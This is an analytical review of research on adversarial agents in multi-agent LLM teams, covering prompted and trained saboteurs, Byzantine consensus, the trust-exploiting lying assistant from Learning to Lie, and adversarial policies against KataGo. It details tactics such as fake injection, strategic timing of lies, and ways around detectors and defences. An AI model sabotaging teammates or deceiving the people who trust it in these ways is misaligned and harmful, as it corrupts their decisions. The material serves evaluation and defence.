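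Best-of-N therefore raised the known loss from 7.9 points to 11.1, while the strongest attack caused a loss of 43.5. Most of the difference came from training. The untrained model caused a loss of 13.7 points when it used the simulation to choose its messages, and the trained model caused a loss of 37.0 without the simulation. Selection is limited to what a model already writes, which training can change. Training also had a large effect in two-sided debates before a judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a debater trained with self-play won 82.5% of its debates against its version from before that training.

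### Four tactics written by hand

Xie and colleagues were interested in agents that appear cooperative while working against the team. They created their malicious agents by prompt, with one prompt for each tactic:

- Suboptimal fixation: arguing for a defensible but worse solution.
- Reframing misalignment: moving the discussion to a slightly different problem.
- Fake injection: presenting invented facts as settled knowledge.
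- Execution delay: burying the discussion in needless detail.

All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the centralised teams, a coordinator plans the work and combines the results. In the decentralised teams, agents discuss the task as equals and vote. In the layered teams, an analyst passes the task to a solver, which passes a solution to a validator. Huang and colleagues would probably have called this arrangement linear. Each team had one malicious agent, placed at random. The teams were given 100 questions from each of six datasets: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), arithmetic, short biographies, and programming (HumanEval).

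The table shows the average accuracy loss in points over the six datasets, calculated from the scores that Xie and colleagues report. The last row uses the most damaging tactic for each dataset.

| Tactic | Decentralised | Centralised | Layered | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Reframing misalignment | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Fake injection | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
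| Execution delay | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Worst tactic per dataset | 20.8 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 16.4 |

The most damaging tactic depended on the task. On every dataset except school mathematics, the same tactic was worst under all three structures: suboptimal fixation on both multiple-choice sets, fake injection on biographies and arithmetic, and reframing on programming. On school mathematics, the worst tactic was different for each structure. An adversary that always used fake injection would lower the teams' scores by 13.4 points on average, and one that matched its tactic to the dataset would lower them by 16.4.

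The 16.4 figure is probably somewhat too high. With only 100 questions per result, the reported uncertainty is often four or five points, and taking the largest of four uncertain results favours those that were high by chance. Measuring the chosen tactics on held-out tasks would remove this bias. However, the regular pattern across structures suggests that much of the advantage is real.

Execution delay looks harmless in the table because it was meant to waste resources. It increased the amount of text the models processed by 56% in decentralised teams, 49% in layered teams and 25% in centralised teams. An experiment that defined D(p) by accuracy alone would drop this tactic, although the operator would be paying for the extra processing.

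Xie and colleagues describe layered teams as highly robust, but centralised teams lost less on average, and reframing lowered the layered teams' score on school mathematics from 94% to 69%. The good result for centralised teams has the same weakness as random placement in other experiments, because Xie and colleagues did not separately test a malicious coordinator, which they expect to do much more damage.

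A team's resistance to one tactic may not carry over to another. Amayuelas and colleagues found that adding members to a debate, up to six in total, raised the team's accuracy despite the adversary. When Xie and colleagues tested reframing on programming tasks, accuracy fell from 56% with three members to 31% with six. The comparison is loose, since it assumes that six honest agents would do about as well as three. A plausible reason for the difference is that additional honest voters dilute one wrong vote, but may all follow a discussion that has already moved to the wrong problem.

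Xie and colleagues also propose a detector for malicious agents and report how often it recognises each tactic. These rates are weak evidence of how well it would detect an adversary that adapts, because the test covers only fixed tactics.

### Would a longer list be enough?

A list of tactics widens the search, but only to tactics the researchers thought of. Generating several attacks and using the highest-scoring one is a basic form of optimisation, and it can find an argument the researchers would not have thought of. But the choice is limited to what the model happens to write. If one argument in a thousand has some unusual and effective form, ten attempts have about a 1% chance of including it.

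The objection that researchers only need a longer list of tactics has some merit. Anyone can read a list, repeat the test and see which behaviour caused the harm. A language model could also suggest hundreds of new tactics, much as AutoTransform already uses one to come up with mistakes. The choice of tactic also mattered more in Xie and colleagues' experiment than best-of-N selection did in the debates: fake injection did almost 13 points more harm than execution delay, while selection added about 7. Selection alone would not have closed a gap of that kind, because every candidate argument defended the same wrong answer in the same way.

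However, a saboteur can carry out a listed tactic well or badly. Amayuelas and colleagues kept the tactic fixed and found that choosing better arguments still increased the harm. Ju and colleagues trained an adversary that learned to present plausible derivations, assert its answer confidently and claim that the group already agreed. All of these tactics could easily appear on a handwritten list, and the claim of agreement is close to fake injection. Yet the trained adversary did more than five times as much harm as the untrained model. Its advantage must have come largely from how and when it used these tactics.

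A longer list also leaves out combinations of tactics. With ten tactics and three rounds, an adversary that can change tactic each round has 1,000 possible sequences, before counting differences in wording. Testing them all would be impractical, so researchers would have to try some, keep the most harmful and look for improvements among similar sequences. The list would then be a starting point for optimisation, which is probably its best use. It supplies different kinds of attack that a search from a single instruction might miss, and researchers can use the search to measure how much harm each kind can do.

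## Byzantine agents in a consensus game

A red team cannot try every attack, however long it searches. For certain failures, researchers in distributed computing can instead prove that a system works whatever its faulty members do, so no red team is needed for the cases the proof covers.

### Three generals and a traitor

The idea came out of the design of SIFT, an aircraft-control computer meant to keep working when some of its processors failed. Its designers first assumed that majority votes would settle any disagreement among the processors. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that this fails because a faulty processor can report different values to different neighbours, so the honest processors count different votes.

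Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story, mainly to give it a memorable name. Generals camped around a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, and some of them are traitors who may do anything they like. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and the generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

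- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

The Byzantine generals problem assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. With n generals, at most f of them traitors, and unsigned messages, a procedure that solves the problem exists only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

Three generals can't guarantee consensus if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second honestly passes this on. The first lieutenant receives the same messages as before,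 so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order he received and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

Pease and colleagues proved that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, however many rounds of messages they exchange. The same requirement holds even if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

A fourth general makes agreement possible. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the true order twice, which is a majority whatever the traitor tells him. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same decision. These two cases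 cover everything a single traitor could do, including strategies that nobody has thought of.

Using the earlier notation, let D(p) be the probability that attack policy p makes the generals break either condition. The proof shows that the worst case, D*, is zero, which no amount of red teaming could show. This guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions, and it no longer holds if a second general becomes a traitor or if a traitor can impersonate someone else.

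The threshold depends on what traitors can do. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors. A commander who sends two different orders leaves his signature on both. The loyal lieutenants exchange the signed orders, see that he is a traitor, and apply the same rule for choosing between them.

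### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests language models on a similar problem. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposed number and a short public reason for it, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. No number is worth more than any other, so the agents have no conflicting interests.

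Agreement is valid if, when the game stops, all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. If the game stops and these conditions aren't met, the result is invalid. If time runs out, there is no agreement. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models from 2025. The paper reports 25 runs per setting, but its 600 runs without adversaries covered 12 settings, which would be 50 runs per setting.

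Without any adversary, only 41.6% of runs reached valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. A few lines of code could have solved this version in one round, for instance by making every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The models had only a general instruction to look at what most agents were proposing and help the group converge.

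Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four Byzantine agents into a group with eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They report that agreement collapsed with even one Byzantine agent. Most failed games ran out of time, and the groups rarely stopped on an invalid result.

The voting rule explains part of this. With one Byzantine agent there are nine votes, and six end the game. With three there are eleven votes, and eight end it, so if the Byzantine agents never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must do so in the same round. The same is true with four. The researchers told the Byzantine agents that voting to continue was usually best. A program that always sent the same number and never voted to stop would have had the same effect on the vote, but the paper doesn't report that comparison, so we can't tell how much the language model's disruptive arguments added.

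### The price of a warning

In some of the games without adversaries, the researchers warned the agents that Byzantine agents might be present. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of the games with this warning and 75.4% of those without it, and took twice as long when warned. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning possible adversaries makes agreement harder.

The prompts in the paper's appendix suggest a narrower conclusion. In the games without the warning, agents were told that there were no Byzantine agents, that everyone was honest, and that they should trust one another. The 16-point gap is thus the difference between a warning and a reassurance. A third prompt that didn't mention Byzantine agents would show how much each contributed.

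The prompt with the warning also had two conflicting rules for winning. One line required all agents to propose the same number, while another required only the honest agents to do so. An agent that followed the first line would wait for a saboteur that would never agree. This could have caused some of the timeouts in the games with Byzantine agents.

Experiments that measure sabotage need to use the same warning with and without a saboteur, because the warning changes how the whole team behaves. Comparing warned agents who face a saboteur with reassured agents who don't would wrongly attribute to the saboteur about 16 points of harm that the prompts caused.

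The 16 points are how much a warning lowers success in an honest team. In a team with a saboteur, a warning could raise success by more or less than that. If it raised success by 30 points (an invented figure) when a saboteur was present and lowered it by 16.3 points when there was none, it would improve average success only if more than about 35% of games contained a saboteur. Sabotage in real deployments is presumably much rarer, so a general warning in the prompt could easily do more harm than good, at least with models that react to it as strongly as Qwen3-14B did.

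### One strategy under a broad name

The Byzantine agents in the number game could do much less than the traitors of the classical theory. They could not forge identities or block messages, and they had to send the same message to everyone. In the classical three-general case, a traitor prevents agreement by sending the other two generals different messages. The Byzantine agents could not do this, so the classical threshold does not apply to this game. Within these rules, they followed a single prompted strategy. Berdoz and colleagues state both limits.

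The limits hardly affect the finding that Byzantine agents prevented agreement, because one successful strategy is enough to show that an adversary can block the group. The finding that Byzantine agents rarely corrupted the value depends much more on what the adversary was trying to do.

The Byzantine agents were trying to cause deadlock. Their goal in the main prompt was to keep the honest agents from all holding the same number. Under that prompt's rules, an adversary that talked the whole group into a number of its own choosing would have lost. A separate prompt for the voting stage did count agreement on an invalid number as a win, but the proposal instructions were to create confusion or division.

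An adversary that wanted to corrupt the value could pick a number, defend it as though it were an honest starting value, and otherwise cooperate. The honest agents don't know one another's starting numbers, so they couldn't tell that this one was made up. If the group chose one member's number at random, it would choose an adversary's in one game in nine with one Byzantine agent and one in three with four, even if the adversaries had no skill at persuasion. A red team would probably try this simple attack early.

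The low rate of corruption therefore applies to one adversary whose strategy favored deadlock. With 25 runs per setting, even zero corrupted results would be compatible with a true rate above one in ten. A guarantee would have to cover every strategy the rules allow, including the patient one just described. No procedure could guarantee validity under this game's strict test, because when all the starting numbers differ, a Byzantine agent that behaves honestly after choosing its number looks exactly like an honest agent. Any rule that could select an honest agent's number could also select the Byzantine agent's.

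### Does randomness break the guarantees?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that the guarantees of the classical theory do not apply to language models, because those guarantees assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, while the models' outputs are random and their reasoning is opaque.

The original papers don't support the argument in this form. They assume nothing about the faulty members, which may act at random or behave well for years before misbehaving. Nobody has to verify who is faulty, and Pease and colleagues point out that their procedure need not reveal it. Honest members must follow the procedure, but it allows some randomness. In the 1980 version for four processors, an honest processor that doesn't receive an expected message picks a value at random and continues. The value a member contributes can come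 from any source, including a language model, and ordinary code can then relay it and count the votes.

Chu's view of what agreement is worth is better supported. Lamport and colleagues explained in 1982 that majority voting makes a computer reliable only if all working processors produce the same output from the same input, which two honest copies of a language model often don't do. They also warned that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals' problem can only ensure that every processor uses the same values.

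In a debate, a classical protocol could likewise ensure that every honest agent has the same list of votes, but it would not remove the saboteur's wrong vote from the list or correct an honest agent's misconception. Lamport and colleagues did not see this as a serious problem for the generals, because a few traitors can swing a majority only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither plan could be called bad. But a mathematics question has a right answer even when the honest agents are evenly split, so a single wrong vote can do real harm.

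Chu's further point, that the number of compromised agents can grow, is even stronger. The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 requires a limit on f, and if every agent runs the same model, one weakness could compromise them all at once.

The survey also credits Jo and Park with proving that random agents need new verification methods. Chu apparently means *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), which contains no such proof. The paper applies classical tools to language models. Several agents answer a question, others score the answers, and a classical broadcast protocol ensures that every scorer has the same scores. Each scorer then combines the scores using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of false scores can move this median only a limited distance.

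In one example with eight honest scorers, the system still chose a correct answer when up to six Byzantine scorers gave full marks to a bad one, but failed with seven. This matches the limit Jo and Park state for the method. The classical part worked as designed, but the honest scorers ranked one wrong answer above two correct ones, so the quality of the result still depended on the models' judgement.

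### Honest mistakes and hostile agents

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, divide Byzantine agents into two kinds to account for bad judgement. A faulty agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because it is weak or confused. An adversarial agent ignores the protocol and can do anything. Although a classical proof covers both without distinguishing them, an experiment has to treat them separately, because random errors can simulate a weak agent but not an adversary.

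If mistakes count as faults, they reduce the number of adversaries a team can tolerate. For example, suppose a team of ten tolerates three Byzantine agents and contains one adversary. If each of the other nine agents is wrong on 20% of questions, independently of the rest, then three or more of them are wrong on about 26% of questions. Together with the adversary, that makes at least four faults on those questions, which exceeds the team's limit.

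In the protocol that Lee, Yun and colleagues propose, each agent answers the question and then scores its neighbours' answers. It discards up to F answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours the agent is expected to have. If the network has enough connections, a theorem guarantees that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from any reliable agent. Because the scores are the agent's own opinions, a wrong answer that the agent scores highly passes the filter without violating the theorem.

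The protocol did well in experiments. In one, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, faced three adversaries on a set of competition mathematics problems. The honest agents solved every problem on their own. After six rounds of discussion, a majority of them were right on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10% under an older protocol that relies on each agent's self-reported confidence.

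The adversaries always reported full confidence, which directly attacks the older protocol. The new protocol ignores reported confidence, so against it the adversaries were only repeating answers from a weak model. Lee, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this behaviour. A red team attacking the new protocol would look for wrong answers that the other agents score highly, and the best-of-N method from the debate experiments would be an obvious first method to try.

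### Proof for the messages, tests for the judgement

Developers can still use the classical theory for the parts of a team that run on ordinary code. Code can send the same message to every member, check signatures, count votes and apply a fixed rule to numbers. Each of these measures removes some attacks from P, the set of attack policies open to the adversary, so a red team does not have to search for them. Berdoz and colleagues' simulator, for example, already delivered identical messages to everyone.

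In a second number game, some properties of a defence can be proved, while others have to be tested. Ju and colleagues, who trained the most harmful of the debate adversaries described earlier, also put one Byzantine agent in a consensus game with three honest agents. In one defence they tested, each honest agent receives three proposals, and a program removes the highest and the lowest. Two of the three proposals come from honest agents, so the middle number always lies within the range of those two, whatever the Byzantine agent sends.

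But a language model chooses the honest agent's next number after reading the filtered information, and no theorem covers that choice. The Byzantine agent also keeps some influence over the filtered number, because the filter keeps its proposal when it falls between the two honest ones. It could use this influence to prevent the honest agents from agreeing round after round, and only a test against a capable adversary can show how often that would work.

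## An adversary that learns how its team assigns trust

Ju and colleagues ran such a test on the filter. Without an attack, the honest agents agreed in 45.8% of games. With the filter on, they agreed in 46.9% of games against a prompted adversary, so the defence would have looked complete if that had been the only attack tested. An adversary that had practised on a simulation of its teammates lowered the rate to 23.3%. Without the filter, the prompted adversary lowered agreement to 32.4% and the trained one to 14.0%. A simple program that always moved to the end of the scale farthest from the others lowered agreement to 24.4%, further than the prompted model did.

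Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on people in *Learning to Lie*. Their adversary is an AI assistant that predicts how three human teammates will assign trust and uses the prediction to decide when to give them a false answer. They tested two versions on the same task, one with a simple psychological model of trust and the other with a model fitted to data.

### A trivia game with influence points

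The players were 75 university students in teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds. In every round, the team picked a difficulty level and each player answered a trivia question alone. The players then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. At the end of the round, they learned the correct answer and their score.

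The score is the sum of the points that went to members who were right:

Score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ.

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of points that player i gives to member j, and pⱼ is 1 if member j answered correctly and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over three players and four members, because the assistant can receive points but doesn't give any. If each player gives 40 of their 100 points to the assistant, and only the assistant is right, the team scores 120 out of 300.

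Unlike the adversaries in the debates, this assistant gives answers without arguing for them, so its influence depends on its record and on what the players expect of an AI. In one chat log, the players hesitated between Berkshire and Hertfordshire, and one leaned towards Hertfordshire only because the AI had chosen it.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. The players' own accuracy was apparently about 42%, judging by figures covering 375 questions, or 15 teams' worth. The assistant therefore began its attack with a much better record than its teammates. The researchers had fixed its behaviour in the first ten rounds, and it made its own decisions only in the last 15. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), a follow-up study of the same games, nevertheless describes the assistant as using helpful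 behaviour to gain trust before exploiting the team.

### When a lie pays

In each of those 15 rounds, the attacker knew the correct answer and what every player had answered. If it decided to lie, it sided with the player who had the best record so far, provided this player was wrong. A false answer loses the team the points that players give the assistant, but it also lowers their trust, so the next lie may do less harm.

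To weigh the two effects, the attacker simulates future rounds with its model of trust. It estimates the team's score after a true answer and after a false one, assuming that it will choose as harmfully as possible from then on, and gives the answer with the worse result for the team. Musaffar and colleagues call this model-based reinforcement learning, which is related to methods that other researchers have used to train adversaries for games such as Go.

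The psychological model comes from Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which describes one person working with one robot. Trust is a random number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution. After nₛ successes and n_f failures, its average is

(1 + wₛnₛ) / (2 + wₛnₛ + w_f n_f),

where wₛ and w_f measure how strongly the person reacts to successes and failures. Musaffar and colleagues applied the formula to every member of the team and scaled the results so that each player's trust adds up to 1.

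As an invented example, suppose wₛ and w_f are both 1, the assistant has been right in eight of the ten honest rounds, and each player has been right in four. Average trust is then 0.75 in the assistant and 0.42 in each player, so the assistant gets 37.5 of each player's 100 points. A lie in round 11 wastes those 37.5 points. If the assistant also lies in every later round and trust in the players doesn't change, the trust it loses in round 11 reduces the later damage by only about 30 points per player, so lying at once does more harm than waiting.

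If the players react three times as strongly to the assistant's failures, the assistant gets only 31 points in round 11, and an early lie reduces the later damage by about 35, so the attacker does better by telling the truth first. In the last round it has no future influence to protect, so lying is always better. A prompted adversary would have to guess where it stands between these cases, while the attacker can estimate this from the team's behaviour.

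The attacker was still not the worst case for this game. To save computation, the researchers had it tell the truth whenever all three players were right and give a wrong answer whenever all three were wrong. If players are right 42% of the time, independently, these cases make up about a quarter of rounds, so the attacker has a choice in about 11 of 15 rounds. The rule also prevents the attacker from being the only member with the right answer, which might be an effective way to earn trust before an important lie.

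### The weaker attacker and the stronger one

The second attacker replaces the psychological formula with a small neural network that predicts the whole table of points. The researchers fitted the network to games from an initial set of teams. On teams held out from the fitting, it predicted both the score and the division of points better than the psychological model did. The psychological model was slightly better than assuming that everyone gets equal points at predicting scores, but worse at predicting the division of points. The 2026 version of *Learning to Lie* describes the psychological model more favourably in its abstract, as not far behind the network.

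| | Psychological model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Record used to predict trust | Whole game | Last five rounds |
| Planning | To the end of the game | Five rounds ahead |
| Teams attacked | 12 | 13 |
| Attack rounds compared with honest rounds | p = 0.12 | p < 0.01 |

Average scores fell under both attackers, but only the drop under the neural-network attacker was statistically significant. The difference between the two attackers was also significant (p < 0.05). A p-value of 0.12 means that an attack with no effect would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed in about 12% of experiments.

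A study that tested only the first attacker could have reported that human teams resist a strategic, lying assistant. Readers would have had little reason to suspect that this attacker was weak, because it tracked trust and planned up to 15 rounds ahead, making it more sophisticated than any prompted adversary in the earlier experiments. The second attacker was stronger even though it planned fewer rounds ahead, perhaps because errors in a poor model of trust add up over a long simulation.

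Musaffar and colleagues conclude that both attackers can harm teams. For the first attacker, this is plausible but not established. The p-value of 0.12 is too high to establish harm, but with only 12 teams it doesn't rule harm out. If the test compares each team with itself, 12 teams give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only when it is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the teams' changes.

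The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trust model, because the attackers also differed in how far ahead they planned and in their objectives. The first maximised the gap between the team's expected score without the assistant and its score with it, while the second minimised the score with it. In the psychological model, these objectives are equivalent because the assistant can't change the score the team would get without it. The players answer before seeing the assistant's answer, and their trust in one another depends only on their own records. However, the first attacker also had a penalty based on its ratio of right to wrong answers, which the researchers added to compensate for its model's performance. That penalty may have made it lie at the wrong times.

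### Harm without a control group

Fatigue and harder questions seem unlikely to have contributed to the drop, since the mix of difficulty levels hardly changed and the players' accuracy rose slightly, from about 42% to 45%. They can't be ruled out, because each team's first ten rounds served as its baseline and no team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant.

It is harder to tell how much of the harm came from planning. If players give 37.5% of their points to an assistant that is right 75% of the time, and the rest to members who are right 42% of the time, they score about 54 out of 100. If the assistant turns bad and they immediately stop giving it points, they score 42. The team loses 12 points without believing any lies, because it has lost its most accurate member. This loss counts as harm under the definition of D(p) used so far, since an honest assistant would have prevented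 it, but causing it takes no strategy. Comparing the planning attacker with an assistant that lied equally often but at random would show how much the timing added.

Under the stronger attacker, the players gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers (p < 0.001 for the slope), but Musaffar and colleagues observe that this distrust came too late to prevent the damage. The players also didn't learn to trust their best teammate more or their worst one less, so the points they took from the assistant didn't reliably go to someone better.

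Any trust remaining after round 25 would be useless to the attacker, so the fall in trust doesn't show that the attacker failed. In an ongoing deployment, an attacker would have more reason to preserve trust.

### Language models on replayed games

Musaffar and colleagues also tested whether language models would assign trust better than people. They replayed the human games to GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind current models. Each model saw who had been right in earlier rounds, the current answers and the players' chat, and divided the points itself. It didn't see the question, because it might have known the answer from training.

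This test used replayed games rather than a live team of models, so the models' decisions couldn't change the discussion or anyone's answer. Replaying the games is still reasonable for measuring how a model divides points. The attacker based its decisions on who had been right, not on the points it received, so it would have given the same answers whatever the models did. The subtitle referred to "Teams of LLMs" in 2025 but only to "LLMs" in 2026, which fits the experiment better.

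All four models scored significantly lower in the attack rounds, with p < 0.01 for three of them and p < 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini. The drop was largest for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Musaffar and colleagues suggest an early error may grow as the reasoning continues, but they caution that these models seem more affected mainly because they scored higher before the attack.

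A simpler explanation is that the reasoning models had relied more on the assistant while it was honest. Suppose one model gives the assistant 60% of its points and another gives it 30%, with the rest going to players who are right 42% of the time. While the assistant is right 75% of the time, the models score about 62 and 52 out of 100. If its accuracy then falls to 25% (an invented figure) and neither model adjusts, they score about 32 and 37. The first model loses twice as much because it gave the assistant twice the share of points, which was the better choice while the assistant was honest. This could happen even if its reasoning were no more fragile than the second model's.

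Two details of the instructions complicate the comparison with people. The models were warned that a teammate might deliberately keep giving wrong answers, while the researchers told the human players only to form an opinion of the AI. The instructions also included a worked example that mistakenly added the points of a member who was wrong, giving a score of 55 instead of 45.

The attacker's models of trust described people, so the replay measures how well an attack designed for people carries over to language models. A red team looking for the worst case would fit a new trust model to how language models divide points. Ju and colleagues fit their simulation to language models, but the resulting attack's effectiveness still depended on which model the honest agents used. It was the strongest attack on four of the six models tested and had no effect on one, Gemma 3 12B.

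### The part played by immediate feedback

Musaffar and colleagues write that their attack's limitations make it "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios", chiefly because it needs accurate information about who was right. A trivia game provides this after every round, but a medical team may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and for some decisions it never becomes clear who was right.

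Slow feedback would hamper the team too. The players withdrew their trust because they saw the assistant's mistakes as soon as each round ended. If they had learned the answers ten rounds later, the attacker would have predicted their trust less accurately, but it could also have lied for longer before they reacted. Musaffar and colleagues speculate that harm might be greater without immediate feedback. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

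Optimisation made the adversary stronger in this experiment, but the task was artificial. Researchers could study teams that rarely find out who was right by revealing the correct answers later, refitting the attacker, and comparing it with an assistant that is always honest and one that lies at random.

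## Trained adversaries in Go and in cooperative games

The attacker in the trivia game had to learn about its teammates from a limited number of games with people. An attacker that faces a computer program can practise for as long as its designers can pay for the computing, because they can run a frozen copy of the program repeatedly. In two-player games, this kind of practice has revealed weaknesses that years of ordinary play had not revealed.

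### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents, which they call adversarial policies, to make one particular victim play badly. An adversarial policy can affect what the victim sees only through its own actions in the game. Because the victim stays fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find winning actions.

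The victims were simulated robots that had learned by competing against one another. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but now won 99% of games against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, which shows that strange behaviour alone was not enough. A test with only these blockers would have made the runner look robust. Pappu and colleagues' survival exercises may have had the same weakness.

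The rules of a game limit what an attacker can do. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, a lower share than the best ordinary opponents won. A trained attacker may not be the strongest one available, so evaluators should also test with simpler attackers.

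After further training against the adversary, the runner lost only about 10% of games to it. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the original had. The new adversary tripped the runner by lying in its way.

### Beating a frozen KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

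The attacker started with a random network and played against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on any position, but not access to its weights. A beginner would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so the attacker first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, it faced later versions and then KataGo with more search.

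The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

They then trained a new attacker against the patched version. This attacker exploited a very different weakness, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour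 per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The search stopped at the passing trick because that was enough to win, and it found the ring attack only after a patch had made the trick useless. A red team that stops at its first success may therefore know only the easiest weakness. To find others, it can block that attack for the test and search again.

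The attacker that beat KataGo loses to amateurs, because it wins only by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo's play. An adversary's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do to a given opponent. Showing that the red team is more capable overall doesn't establish that D(a) ≤ D(r), meaning that a real model would do no more harm than the red team's best policy, because a weaker adversary may have learned the one strategy that works.

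People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a program while playing. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes him as an amateur player.

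Pelrine's success weakens the common objection that a real adversary would not have a red team's affordances. Pelrine carried out the ring attack without the frozen copy of KataGo and the extensive practice that the attacker needed to discover it. Players had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A red team can use its advantages to find an attack that an adversary without them could later copy.

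### Three defences and their new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it against the improved networks, adding about half as much training as it had already received. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

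Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence in later networks, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was an arms race in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the vulnerability. The table shows how newly trained attackers did.

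| Defended program | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine-round arms race | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
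| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the programs had different amounts of search. The separately trained attacker, for example, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defences made attacks harder, but none removed the weakness to rings, which human players easily learn to avoid. In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating positions forbids it.

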